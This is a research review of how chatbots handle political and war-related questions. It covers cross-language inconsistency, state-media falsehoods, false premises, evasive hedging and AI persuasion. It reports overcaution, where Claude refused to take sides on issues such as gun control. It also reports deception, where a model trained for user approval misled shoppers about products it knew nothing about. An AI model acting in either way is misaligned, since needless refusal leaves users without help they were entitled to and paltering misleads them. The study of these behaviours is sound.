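When given no arguments, models picked the same side at least 95 per cent of the time in 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue (38.6 per cent). This shows a strong default choice, but the model isn't necessarily confident in it. A person who thinks one policy is slightly better will choose it every time, and a model may do the same. Repeated forced choices can therefore overstate how sure a model is, so researchers who want to know whether a hedge matches the model's confidence should also ask for a probability.

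Arguments changed the models' stances on many issues, and Grok 3 moved the most. Occasionally they backfired, as when one-sided arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 per cent more favourable to a ban. Triedman and Shmatikov call the tendency to change stance in response to arguments "open-mindedness", but they acknowledge that it is also susceptibility to manipulation. A chatbot that searches the web before answering may adopt the stance of whichever pages it finds, which gives people a reason to write pages that support their side.

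When given no arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 refused to choose a side 37.8 per cent of the time on legalising abortion, 68.9 per cent on sanctuary cities and 83.3 per cent on gun control. These rates are much higher than the 5 per cent Anthropic measured for Claude Opus 4.1, mainly because the tasks differ. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude may keep its political opinions to itself but should help users on either side make their case.

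Claude refused much less often when it was given arguments, even if each side had the same number. Balanced arguments give a model little new reason to favour either position, so a lack of evidence probably wasn't why Claude had refused. The change in the task seems a likelier cause, since weighing documents looks less like giving a personal opinion on gun control. For these questions, at least, refusal seems to have depended more on how the researchers asked than on how uncertain the model was.

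## How models answer questions about wars, borders and blame

Most tests of even-handedness compare how models treat opposing American parties and policies. In a war, the opposing sides are governments, often with their own news agencies and languages, and they dispute many of the facts. A chatbot asked about a war can therefore be wrong about what happened before it addresses who was to blame.

### News from the same day

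By early 2026 the better chatbots were accurate on undisputed facts. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on news that broke after their training. On each of 14 days in February 2026, the researchers collected articles from six regional BBC News services. Gemini 3 Flash turned them into 25 multiple-choice questions per service, in the language of the articles, and the chatbots could search the web. One question was which city hosted the second round of American-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia.

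Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6 per cent of the 2,100 questions correctly, compared with 95.0 per cent for Grok 4, 93.7 for Gemini 3 Pro, 90.4 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 85.0 for GPT-5. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69.0 per cent. The multiple-choice format raises all these scores, because choosing among five options is easier than answering unaided. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions, average accuracy fell from 87 to about 71 per cent.

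Accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 per cent in English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish, but only 79.3 per cent in Hindi, where every chatbot scored lowest. BBC Hindi carries more local stories, which chatbots handle badly in any language, but this explains only part of the gap. The researchers also sent every query from American servers, which may have steered the searches towards English pages. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet.

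Most of the 1,497 wrong answers came from poor searching. In 38.8 per cent of them the chatbot found nothing relevant enough, and in 32.7 per cent it relied on a different source with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7 per cent of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language shipping sites gave 10 to 12 per cent, and a chatbot that used the English figure was marked wrong.

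That scoring is reasonable for a date or a quotation, but less so for the number of people killed in an air strike, where two careful news organisations can publish different figures on the same day. A good answer would give both figures and their sources, but a multiple-choice test doesn't allow it. The audit therefore tests how well chatbots find reported facts much more than how they handle disputed ones.

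### Questions with a false premise

Accuracy fell sharply when the question contained a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", which was the right choice. One question asked what share of the Project 2025 policy agenda the White House had begun or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation, but the article's figure of 53 per cent came from the Center for Progressive Reform.

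The researchers also checked whether each chatbot flagged or corrected the error in its reasoning. The table combines their results with a figure for Gemini 3 Pro from Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the same researchers.

| Chatbot | Ordinary questions right | False premises flagged | Right choice despite a false premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 59% | 70% |
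| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 36% | 19% |

GPT-5 did barely better than random guessing, which would score 16.7 per cent. Claude's result is less bad than it looks, because in at least 32 of the 100 cases it flagged the error but then picked a specific option, so someone reading the whole answer would have been warned.

Grok's lead is harder to interpret. Suzgun and colleagues attribute it to Grok's search, which often found the true facts even when Grok hadn't noticed the error. But a chatbot that chose "Insufficient information" out of general caution would also have scored well. The ordinary questions didn't offer that option, so we can't tell from the test how often each chatbot would have chosen it needlessly. Newer models have since replaced all four and may score quite differently.

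An earlier German study shows that ignorance isn't the only reason models accept false premises. In *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025) tested models on the positions German parties declared before the 2024 European election. They first asked models directly whether a party held a position. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, which the party opposes.

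GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41.4 per cent of its answers to loaded questions and rejected it in 38.1 per cent. The remaining 20.5 per cent were too imprecise to classify. Imprecise answers were the most common response from a small Llama model, at 48.1 per cent.

Even when GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false version all three times in only 52.7 per cent of cases. It answered 89.5 per cent of direct questions correctly when the right answer was yes, but only 63.6 per cent when it was no. These models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the test is still a good one because it measures separately whether a model answers questions about a fact correctly and whether it corrects a false version of that fact.

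"Who is profiting from keeping this war going?" is loaded in the same way, but is harder to answer. A party's declared position on the euro is on record, but it may be uncertain whether anyone is deliberately prolonging a war. A chatbot would need to say how well the evidence supports the accusation, because simply correcting the premise might be as wrong as accepting it.

### False claims from state media

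Governments also spread false claims deliberately. In *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten such claims for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. Five claims were about Taiwan, and five targeted the West and involved international events such as the war in Iran. They put each claim to each chatbot in English and Mandarin, once as a neutral question and once in the voice of someone who already believed it.

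The chatbots repeated the false claims in 24 per cent of their English answers and 33 per cent of their Mandarin ones. One claim was that millions of Taiwanese had signed an online petition to impeach their president, Lai Ching-te. Mistral's chatbot answered that there was no credible evidence of this when asked neutrally in English, but when asked in Mandarin it answered yes and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

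| Subject of the claim | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 33% | 38% |
| The West | 15% | 25% |

The subject mattered more than the language. Lin and Blachez suggest that foreign media report little local news from Taiwan, so Chinese state media dominate the sources. This is plausible and would explain why even English answers about Taiwan were wrong a third of the time. They also write that the gap between the two subjects is wider in Mandarin, but their figures show a gap of 13 points in Mandarin and 18 in English.

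The results for single chatbots are much weaker evidence, because each chatbot answered only 20 of these questions in each language. Meta AI's rise from 10 per cent in English to 25 per cent in Mandarin is a difference of three answers, and DeepSeek's rise from 30 to 50 per cent is a difference of four. ChatGPT had the lowest combined rate, at 13 per cent, and was one of three chatbots that did worse in English. The versions also differed widely in age. NewsGuard lists the recent ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Grok-2 and Gemini 2.0, which their makers had long since replaced.

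The problem extends beyond Chinese claims to Russian and Iranian ones. Researchers gave Claude 10 false claims from Russian propaganda and 10 from Iranian propaganda, and it made several mistakes even on ordinary questions, according to Ynet's *Claude increasingly trips over Russian, Iranian propaganda, report says*.

NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) counts repeating a false claim separately from refusing to judge it. Eleven chatbots repeated false claims in 20 per cent of answers, gave no real response in 5 per cent and debunked the claim in 75 per cent. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found a repetition rate above 28 per cent in January 2026, but each audit uses new claims, so the higher rate doesn't show that chatbots got worse.

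NewsGuard's three categories have no obvious place for an answer that treats a false claim and its rebuttal as equally credible, so its rates don't measure how common false balance is. Tests that combine several faults are even less informative. Forum AI asked four leading chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, including foreign affairs, and found that 90 per cent of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36 per cent of those answers contained a factual error. Most of the failures must therefore have been about bias or sources, where the verdict depends more on who is judging.

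### The same air strike in two languages

The best-known evidence that a chatbot's account of a war depends on the user's language comes from *How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT* (Kazenwadel and Steinert, 2023). The researchers repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular air strikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli strikes, and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish strikes on Kurdish areas. The estimates were 27 per cent lower, give or take 11 points, in the attacker's language.

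The 50 strikes were selected at random and included one on the Nuseirat refugee camp in Gaza on 21 August 2014, according to Swissinfo. ChatGPT also reported more women and children among the dead, and more often described the strikes as indiscriminate, when answering in the language of the group under attack. It was more likely to deny that a strike had taken place when answering in the attacker's language.

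GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a chatbot that searches the web might now find the same report in either language. The result also doesn't establish which language gave the more accurate numbers, since the higher estimates could be exaggerated. But the user's language is no evidence of how many people died, so it shouldn't change the estimate. In the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, Steinert warned that such differences could reinforce information bubbles along linguistic lines. Users would rarely notice, because few people ask the same question in two languages.

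A chatbot with a systematic difference of this kind can't be calibrated in both languages. A calibrated forecaster's average probability equals the share of claims that turn out true, and that share is the same in every language. Suppose a chatbot judges many claims of the form "this strike killed more than 20 people", and gives them an average probability of 0.6 in Arabic and 0.4 in Hebrew. If 60 per cent of the claims are true, the Hebrew average is too low, and if half are true, both averages are wrong.

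If the averages are equal and only the individual answers differ, the chatbot could be calibrated in both languages, since vague and precise forecasts can be equally calibrated. It would still be less accurate than it could be. If it gives the same claim a probability of f in one language and g in the other, and the outcome o is 1 or 0, then:

[(f − o)² + (g − o)²] / 2 = [(f + g)/2 − o]² + (f − g)² / 4

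The left side is the average Brier score of the two answers. Whatever the outcome, the chatbot could remove the last term by giving the average of f and g in both languages. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the last term is 0.04. A chatbot that flatly names one claimant in Greek and the other in Turkish does worse, because at most half of its answers can be right.

The test for faithful uncertainty can miss differences between languages. A model could give one figure in all 100 Hebrew samples and a different one in all 100 Arabic samples. Repeated sampling in either language alone would show complete confidence. Researchers who want to measure a model's uncertainty about a war should sample its answers to the same question in more than one language.

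### Who owns it, and who is justified

Territorial disputes are a natural test of consistency because each claimant often has its own language. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch built BorderLines, a dataset of multiple-choice questions about 251 disputed territories, written in the claimants' 49 languages. One question is whether the Spratly Islands belong to China, the Philippines or Vietnam. The models they tested, which are now old, often gave different answers in different languages.

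More recent models had the same problem. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on seven international disputes, with questions in the languages of both sides. The models' stance reversed between the languages in 18 of the 49 combinations of model and dispute (36.7 per cent). When asked about the Aegean islands, GPT-4o mini favoured Greece in Greek and Türkiye in Turkish.

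Some of the differences may come from translation. The researchers used machine translation, and their printed Russian version of "Which side is justified" in the Ukraine war leaves out justification and asks roughly which side "came forward" in the conflict. They call such shifts in meaning unlikely, which seems too confident given that example. The mistake probably didn't inflate the number of reversals on that question, though, since they recorded none among the seven models.

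Alali and colleagues also put 24 issues to nine models in English, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek, and asked each question in three different wordings. All nine models answered that Ukraine was justified in the war that began in 2022, though the two small open models also gave the opposite answer at least once. All nine also named the Palestinians when asked which side was justified in their conflict with Israel.

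On Kashmir, eight of the nine models favoured India overall, but seven of those eight favoured Pakistan in at least one wording of the question. Recording their stance as "India" therefore makes it look much firmer than it was. If these models answered an ordinary question about Kashmir by listing both sides' arguments, the answer would reflect their own inconsistency. That would not be true of a similar answer about who was justified in 2022, because most of them gave one answer to that question consistently.

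Agreement between models doesn't prove them right, and "justified" is partly a moral word. The high rate of verdicts is also weak evidence of how often models normally take sides, because many prompts ended with the two parties' names in brackets, which makes a model more likely to pick one.

The question "Who owns Crimea?" needs to be split into who controls the peninsula and whose claim other states support before anyone can judge an answer. Eight models said Ukraine and one said Russia. Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014 and claims it as its own, while the UN General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity that year by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. A chatbot can state all of this without hedging. The reply that ownership "is disputed" is true, but it omits who controls Crimea and how few states voted with Russia.

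Models can also be too firm. Asked whether demands for democracy had triggered the Arab Spring, GPT-5 answered yes and called them the primary driver. After a brief counterargument, it answered no and said democracy was not the main motivation. Both answers mentioned corruption, unemployment and dignity, so they used much the same facts but ranked the causes differently. "Probably" would have been more accurate than either yes or no.

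Benchmarks of foreign-policy advice require models to make a decision. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS, the Washington think tank, gave seven models 400 scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), covering escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended more escalatory actions than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models also often recommended less escalation to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. All seven models are now outdated, but the result still suggests that models that would list similar considerations may weigh them very differently when they have to choose.

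### Refusals, official lines and balanced answers

A chatbot that doesn't give its own assessment of a war may be refusing, repeating a government's position or setting out several views. Tests that record only whether the model took a side can fail to distinguish these responses. Users can easily notice a refusal, but a government's position can sound like a confident answer, and they may not know whose position it is.

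DeepSeek, a model from a Chinese company, clearly repeated an official line in tests by Alali and colleagues. When asked about human rights violations in Xinjiang, it answered that any allegations were "unfounded and often politically motivated", and it kept that position after a counterargument that mentioned more than a million people. The other eight models answered that China was committing violations there. DeepSeek's position may be less fixed than this exchange suggests, because the researchers' table shows that its stance changed under two of the four types of variation in the question.

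The language of a question can change the kind of answer a user gets, even from an American company's chatbot. Lin and Blachez asked Inflection's chatbot to write a post claiming that American officials had failed to turn up to an expensive banquet with Taiwan's foreign minister. In English it refused because the claim was false. In Mandarin it did not address the request and replied that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. Common propaganda phrases of this kind appeared in 7 per cent of English answers to the ordinary questions and 18 per cent of Mandarin ones.

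Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, measured the different kinds of answer separately. They had two American and two Chinese models write letters, reports, stories and other texts about 60 political issues, in English and Chinese. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text as entirely or mostly favourable, neutral, mostly or entirely critical, or a refusal. The table gives some results for issues concerning China, with the English figure first.

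| Model | Neutral | Entirely favourable | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 54.0% / 49.9% | 6.0% / 22.1% | 1.4% / 0.9% |
| Llama 3.3 | 46.9% / 43.8% | 7.0% / 16.7% | 1.5% / 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.4% / 43.4% | 10.9% / 30.2% | 0.5% / 3.7% |
| Qwen-3 | 58.4% / 44.9% | 6.3% / 29.5% | 1.7% / 5.3% |

Neutral texts were the most common kind in every case, but usually made up only about half of the total. The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese, as one might expect under China's rules. But DeepSeek's refusals rose by about 3 points while its entirely favourable texts rose by about 19, so counting only refusals would miss most of the change.

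GPT-4o mini's favourable share rose by 16 points, nearly as much as DeepSeek's, although no Chinese company built it. This suggests that, besides any deliberate choice by Chinese developers, the Chinese text in models' training data matters a good deal. Lin and Blachez cite a May 2026 study in *Nature* that supports this explanation. It found that in a widely used training dataset, almost a quarter of the content about Chinese leaders and institutions substantially overlapped with state-coordinated phrasing.

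The model's country of origin still affected its answers. Chinese models wrote more critically about the American role in the war in Ukraine and American policy on Taiwan, and more favourably about China's treatment of the Uyghurs. Across all 60 issues, language affected the mix of stances slightly more than country of origin did, but origin had the larger effect on most issues about the United States.

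The "neutral" category includes both balanced and equivocal texts, so the table can't show how many neutral answers were evasive. Not every favourable text is propaganda, since the issues included panda diplomacy as well as Tibet. The models were asked to write about an issue, which may produce different stances from asking them directly who is to blame.

Buyl and colleagues found similar national differences with a less direct method in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked models to describe political figures in the six official UN languages, then analysed the moral assessments in the descriptions. The assessments differed between models from different regions, and between languages within the same model. The method is useful because a model's descriptions of people may contain political verdicts even if it was trained to avoid giving them.

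### Why recent wars are harder

A war can continue after the date when a model's training text ends. When Suzgun and colleagues switched off web search, accuracy on American and Canadian news fell by 31 to 46 percentage points, to between 51 and 61 per cent. That is still well above the 20 per cent expected from guessing, because many stories continue older ones. This reliance on older information may also mislead users, since a model trained on accounts of how a war began can write fluently about last week's fighting without any information about what happened.

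Models that search the web can draw on partisan sources. In the NewsGuard test, models cited the Chinese sites of Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, nine times when answering in Mandarin and never when answering in English. Avoiding certain languages wouldn't solve this, since Microsoft's Copilot supported the false petition story with an English-language site that French officials have traced to employees of Chinese state media. Triedman and Shmatikov's experiment with one-sided arguments suggests that such sources can affect a model's verdict as well as the facts it reports.

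The law also affects which sources a chatbot uses. Grok cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its responses in the Stanford audit, while Claude and GPT-5 almost never did, probably in part because the BBC restricts automated copying of its pages. A state outlet that wants the widest audience has less reason to block chatbots. Two chatbots may therefore draw on quite different news outlets to answer the same question about a war, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reporting.

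Casualty figures are difficult even for specialists to estimate. *Estimating conflict losses and reporting biases* uses a statistical model to combine reports of losses in Ukraine, allowing for each source's bias. It concludes that each side probably overstates the other's personnel losses, that Russian sources understate Russia's own, and that Russia has lost more personnel than Ukraine.

Partisan numbers are useful if you know which way they are biased. If Russian sources understate Russia's losses and Ukrainian sources overstate them, the true number is probably between the two. A chatbot that writes "Russia says one figure and Ukraine says another" reports the dispute accurately but leaves out what readers can infer from the figures. It could give the range, explain why each end is likely to be off, and add that Russia has probably lost more people.

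Published ranges can also mislead. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a standard source on war deaths, gives low, best and high estimates, and readers often treat the low and high figures as the limits of uncertainty. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) calls this a misuse and asks experts how far the true number could be from the best estimate. Their answers give a probability distribution, which a calibrated statement about a death toll needs. The distribution doesn't cover deaths in events that nobody reported, some of which may never be discovered.

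## When a balanced answer is evasive

A chatbot's answer can list accurate facts about the war in Ukraine and still dodge the question. But critics who call it evasive need to show more than the lack of a conclusion. Their charge rests on four premises:

1. The question has a best-supported answer.
2. The model can produce that answer.
3. The reply withholds it.
4. No good and disclosed reason justifies withholding it.

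If any of these is false, "evasive" is the wrong word. A reply that draws no conclusion because the evidence supports none is accurate. A reply is uninformed if the model can't work out the answer, and reticent if the model openly declines to give it for a good reason. Calling a reply evasive also doesn't imply an intent to hide anything, because the word describes only what the reply leaves out.

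The best-supported answer can be uncertain. It can be "probably Norway" or "the evidence doesn't favour either explanation", as long as it is stated explicitly.

### Three questions about Ukraine

The table applies the premises to three questions. The reply to the first two is the invented answer about who benefits from the war, which lists several beneficiaries and then adds what "some argue". The reply to the third, also invented, is "There are strong arguments on both sides, and it is for Ukrainians to decide."

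| | Who gained revenue? | Did those who gained cause the war? | Is fighting on worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a best-supported answer? | Yes, roughly | Yes: their gains are almost no evidence that they did | Only to the factual parts |
| Can the model produce it? | Yes, if it can search | Probably | It can make forecasts, but may invent a verdict |
| Does the reply withhold it? | It omits the amounts and the order | Yes | It omits the forecasts |
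| Is there a good, disclosed reason? | No | No | Partly, for the question of values |
| Result | Incomplete | Evasive | Partly evasive |

The invented answer is at most mildly evasive about revenue, since it names real gainers. But published estimates allow a rough ranking, which the answer omits without explanation.

The invented answer is evasive about what caused the war. It repeats the accusation that those who gained from the war caused it as something that "some argue", without assessing it. The answer calls the question complex, which might seem to justify this caution, but the complexity is mostly in measuring the gains, and that has little to do with whether those who gained caused the war.

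Whether it is worth fighting on depends partly on forecasts, such as how many people would die and whether Russia would keep to a ceasefire. These can be estimated, though with uncertainty. It also depends on how to weigh lives against freedom from occupation, which is a question of value that evidence alone can't settle. The reply can therefore reasonably omit a verdict, but it should include the forecasts. Its last clause, about who should decide, also doesn't address the question, because it gives no help to someone weighing the decision.

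### Finding out what a model can answer

Researchers can't tell from a vague reply whether the model could have given a better one. They can ask again in a form that requires a commitment, such as having the model rank the parties by how much they gained, estimate the probability that one of them caused the war, or choose between two statements. They should ask many times, varying the wording and the order of the options. If the answers agree, the model probably could have said more than it did.

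Alali and colleagues come close to this in their experiments on whether Russia or Ukraine was justified in 2022. Eight of the nine models still favoured Ukraine overall when the researchers added an argument for Russia, added arguments for both sides, or asked whether Russia was "unjustified" instead of "justified". If one of those eight replied that the matter was too complex to judge, uncertainty would be a poor explanation for its reply.

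The weakness of the method is that a model forced to choose will pick an answer even if it has no basis for doing so. In the same experiments, o3-mini was the only model that stayed neutral on Kashmir when asked directly, but it did not stay neutral under any of the four variations. It is unclear whether the variations revealed a view the model already had or created one.

There is good evidence that forced-choice questions can create the appearance of an opinion. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), models that could answer "equal preference" or "depends" did so for 48.2 to 100 per cent of their stated preferences, depending on the model. Without those options, they would have appeared to have far more opinions. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) also found that forcing models to choose a multiple-choice answer changes the substance of their answers. Tam suggests that the left-wing lean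 measured by political quizzes may come from this format, which doesn't let a model say that there are arguments on both sides.

Other results are more favourable to the method. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested models on multi-stage political scenarios. In one about the minimum wage, GPT-5.4 began neutrally, then gave more weight to a living wage while insisting that the shop owner mattered too. Models often argued both sides but rarely changed position. This suggests some stable preference, though a model may just be staying consistent with what it has already written in the conversation.

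A model can give consistent answers without weighing the questions if it rejects nearly every proposal. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) had models vote in Swiss referendums and found them 81 to 96 per cent consistent across three conditions that gave them different information. But Grok voted yes on only 3 of 48 proposals, which the researchers attribute to an aversion to change.

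Checking whether a model's answers are consistent with one another helps to separate judgments from guesses. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) cites evidence that models' choices between pairs can run in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If a researcher takes five parties and asks a model which party gained more in each of the ten possible pairs, the model can answer in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, of which 5! = 120 form a consistent ranking. A model that guessed at random would produce a consistent ranking about 12 per cent of the time, and would produce the same one twice in a row about once in 8,700 attempts.

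The researcher must also swap the order within each pair. If Norway always comes before India, and both before China, a model that always picks the first name will produce a perfectly consistent ranking.

Probabilities allow a similar check. If a model gives a 70 per cent chance that Norway gained more than India and a 60 per cent chance that it didn't, at least one of the numbers is made up. Another control would be to ask the model who gained most from a war that never took place. If it names a winner just as consistently, its consistency about Ukraine means little.

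### Weasel words and misleading truths

Two common ways of withholding an answer are weasel words and paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines weasel words as vague phrases that avoid a firm statement, such as "many experts say" and "it could be argued". Paltering means using true statements to mislead. The paper treats both as forms of what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

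The invented Ukraine answer contains examples of both. "Some argue" is a weasel phrase because nobody can check who argues it or how well. The list of gains is accurate, but it appears next to a hint that those who gain are prolonging the war, which invites an inference the facts don't support. A careless answer can have the same effect as paltering even if the model has nothing that amounts to an intention to mislead.

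Liang and colleagues used o3-mini to check answers from five 2024 models for weasel words and for paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions, o3-mini flagged weasel words in 36 per cent of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 83 per cent from GPT-4o mini, with the other three models in between. The rate for GPT-4o mini reached 91 per cent on loaded questions about conspiracy theories. When the prompts also stated a left-wing or right-wing viewpoint, paltering by Llama 3.3 rose from 0 to 19 per cent of answers.

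One study of preference training compared two small Llama models before and after they were trained for users' immediate satisfaction. Most of its detailed results come from an imaginary online shop. In one example, a customer asks for a vacuum cleaner with a particular filter. Before the training, the model names the two products that have one. Afterwards, it recommends the cheapest product and says it "may meet your requirement", although it has no information about that product's filter. The word "may" is literally correct, but it makes missing information sound like a good chance that the product has the filter.

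When the model didn't know whether a product had the feature, it claimed that it did in 20.9 per cent of cases before training and 84.5 per cent afterwards. Liang and colleagues also measured how closely its claims followed what it internally treated as true. Let p be the probability the model gives to a statement when asked privately, let y be 1 if it asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it denies it, and let r be the correlation between them. Then:

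Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

A score near 1 on the index means the model's claims have little to do with its beliefs. A model that consistently asserts the opposite of what it believes scores 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. The index rose by 0.285 after training. The researchers conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them.

The effect on political answers was much smaller. Weasel words became about 10 percentage points more common and paltering about 4, compared with 27 and 58 points in the shop. This supports the idea that training for approval can make political answers vaguer, but results from a small model trained to satisfy users immediately are weak evidence about leading chatbots, which are trained on many goals.

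The shop results also suggest that critics of hedging may worry too much about vague words. After training, weasel words had no detectable effect on how well customers chose, while the harm from paltering (misleading people with selected true facts) nearly doubled. If politics is similar, the choice of facts in an answer matters more than the number of times "may" appears.

However, the measure of weasel words has serious problems. The judge's instructions list "might", "could" and "some" as examples, so a well-calibrated statement such as "Russia might break a ceasefire" could count against a model. Many of the political prompts were about values, where "some people believe" may be the most accurate thing to say. The 83 per cent rate therefore does not measure how often answers were evasive.

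People also disagreed about what counted as weasel words. Ten people judged each of 30 replies, and their agreement was 0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched the majority 83.3 per cent of the time, but the majority found weasel words in most replies, so a judge that found them in every reply would also have done well. In a second study, people agreed with the judge 90 per cent of the time, but they had read its reasoning first, which probably influenced them.

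The Bullshit Index avoids some of this subjectivity, but it works only when a model asserts or denies something. If an answer only reports what others argue, there is no claim to compare with the model's belief. The printed results for GPT-4o mini also contain an error. They list a correlation of −0.48 and an index of 0.952, but the formula gives 0.52 for that correlation, so a decimal point is probably in the wrong place.

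### The case for reticence

A model might have a good reason to withhold even an answer it could defend. Many people consult the same model, so its mistakes don't cancel out as those of independent commentators tend to. If a million people ask the same questions of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, they all get the same wrong answer to one question in five.

Models are also very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, spent about 14 minutes in a text conversation with an AI or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

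The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversation did, and the AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders.

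In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But weekly chatbot use could keep renewing the effect, and even a small lasting shift could matter if it moved millions of people in the same direction.

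These AIs were told to persuade, so the experiments don't test ordinary answers. Some evidence suggests that chatbots can persuade without being told to. In a 2024 experiment described in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025), Potter and colleagues had chatbots discuss politics and include their "own subjective thoughts". Participants across the political spectrum became up to two percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. A chatbot that didn't give its opinions might have had less effect.

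Keeping political views private is also normal in some professions. Teachers often don't tell pupils how they vote, since pupils may feel pressure to agree. British civil servants have to serve governments of any party, which would be harder if ministers knew their advisers despised their policies. A chatbot used by people of every party has a similar reason not to share its political preferences.

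### What a balanced answer still does

Withholding a verdict doesn't remove a model's influence. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether the persuader was a person or an AI. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to writing at human length and speed, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

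Confident wording didn't explain the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The AI used fewer intensifying words than they did, and its advantage remained after adjusting for intensifiers and hedges. Adding "some argue" to each claim might therefore do little to reduce the claim's influence. If the finding applies to balanced answers, a list with six facts for one side and two for the other could move readers towards the first side without recommending it.

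Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that the other party had lied or made things up. Users given a list of claims that the model hasn't weighed may be no better at telling good claims from bad, so it is risky to leave that entirely to them.

Stray argues that a chatbot shouldn't aim to leave everyone's opinions unchanged. A developer could train one to do so by penalising any shift in how users intend to vote. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and this training would reward the chatbot for hiding those reasons or arguing against them. He considers a change of opinion legitimate if better arguments and evidence produce it, but not if the chatbot causes it by manipulation, for example by leaving out important facts or perspectives.

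This is why professional reticence is a weaker argument for avoiding verdicts than it seems. The civil service code that limits officials' political activity also requires them to base advice on evidence and not to ignore inconvenient facts. An official can decline to say whether a tax is fair, but must still warn the minister if it will raise only half the expected money. Teachers who hide their votes still correct a pupil who gets the date of an invasion wrong. A chatbot that won't say whether gas profits are evidence of guilt goes further than these professionals, because it withholds a finding rather than an opinion.

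When a model reports findings, one mistake can reach millions of people. That risk is mainly a reason for the model to say how confident it is and show the evidence, rather than to say less, because users can then discount the answer or check it.

### Approximating neutrality

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that no answer can be fully neutral, partly because a moderate position is still a political position and doing nothing can favour whichever side is already stronger. They propose approximating neutrality instead and describe eight ways to do it, four of which apply to a single answer. The invented replies below show how each of these four might answer the question "Did Norway want this war?"

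| Technique | Possible reply | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I don't answer questions about this war." | The user learns nothing about Norway |
| Avoidance | "Norway is a large exporter of gas to Europe." | The user may not notice that the question is still open |
| Reasonable pluralism | "Some people suspect so, while others disagree." | A baseless view can look credible |
| Output transparency | "No, on the evidence I have, which comes mostly from Western sources." | Declaring a possible bias doesn't remove it |

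Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as clear, and avoidance and pluralism as unclear, so it matters whether a model discloses its reason for withholding an answer. Someone who gets a list of views may think it is the whole answer and not know to look elsewhere, as they would after a refusal.

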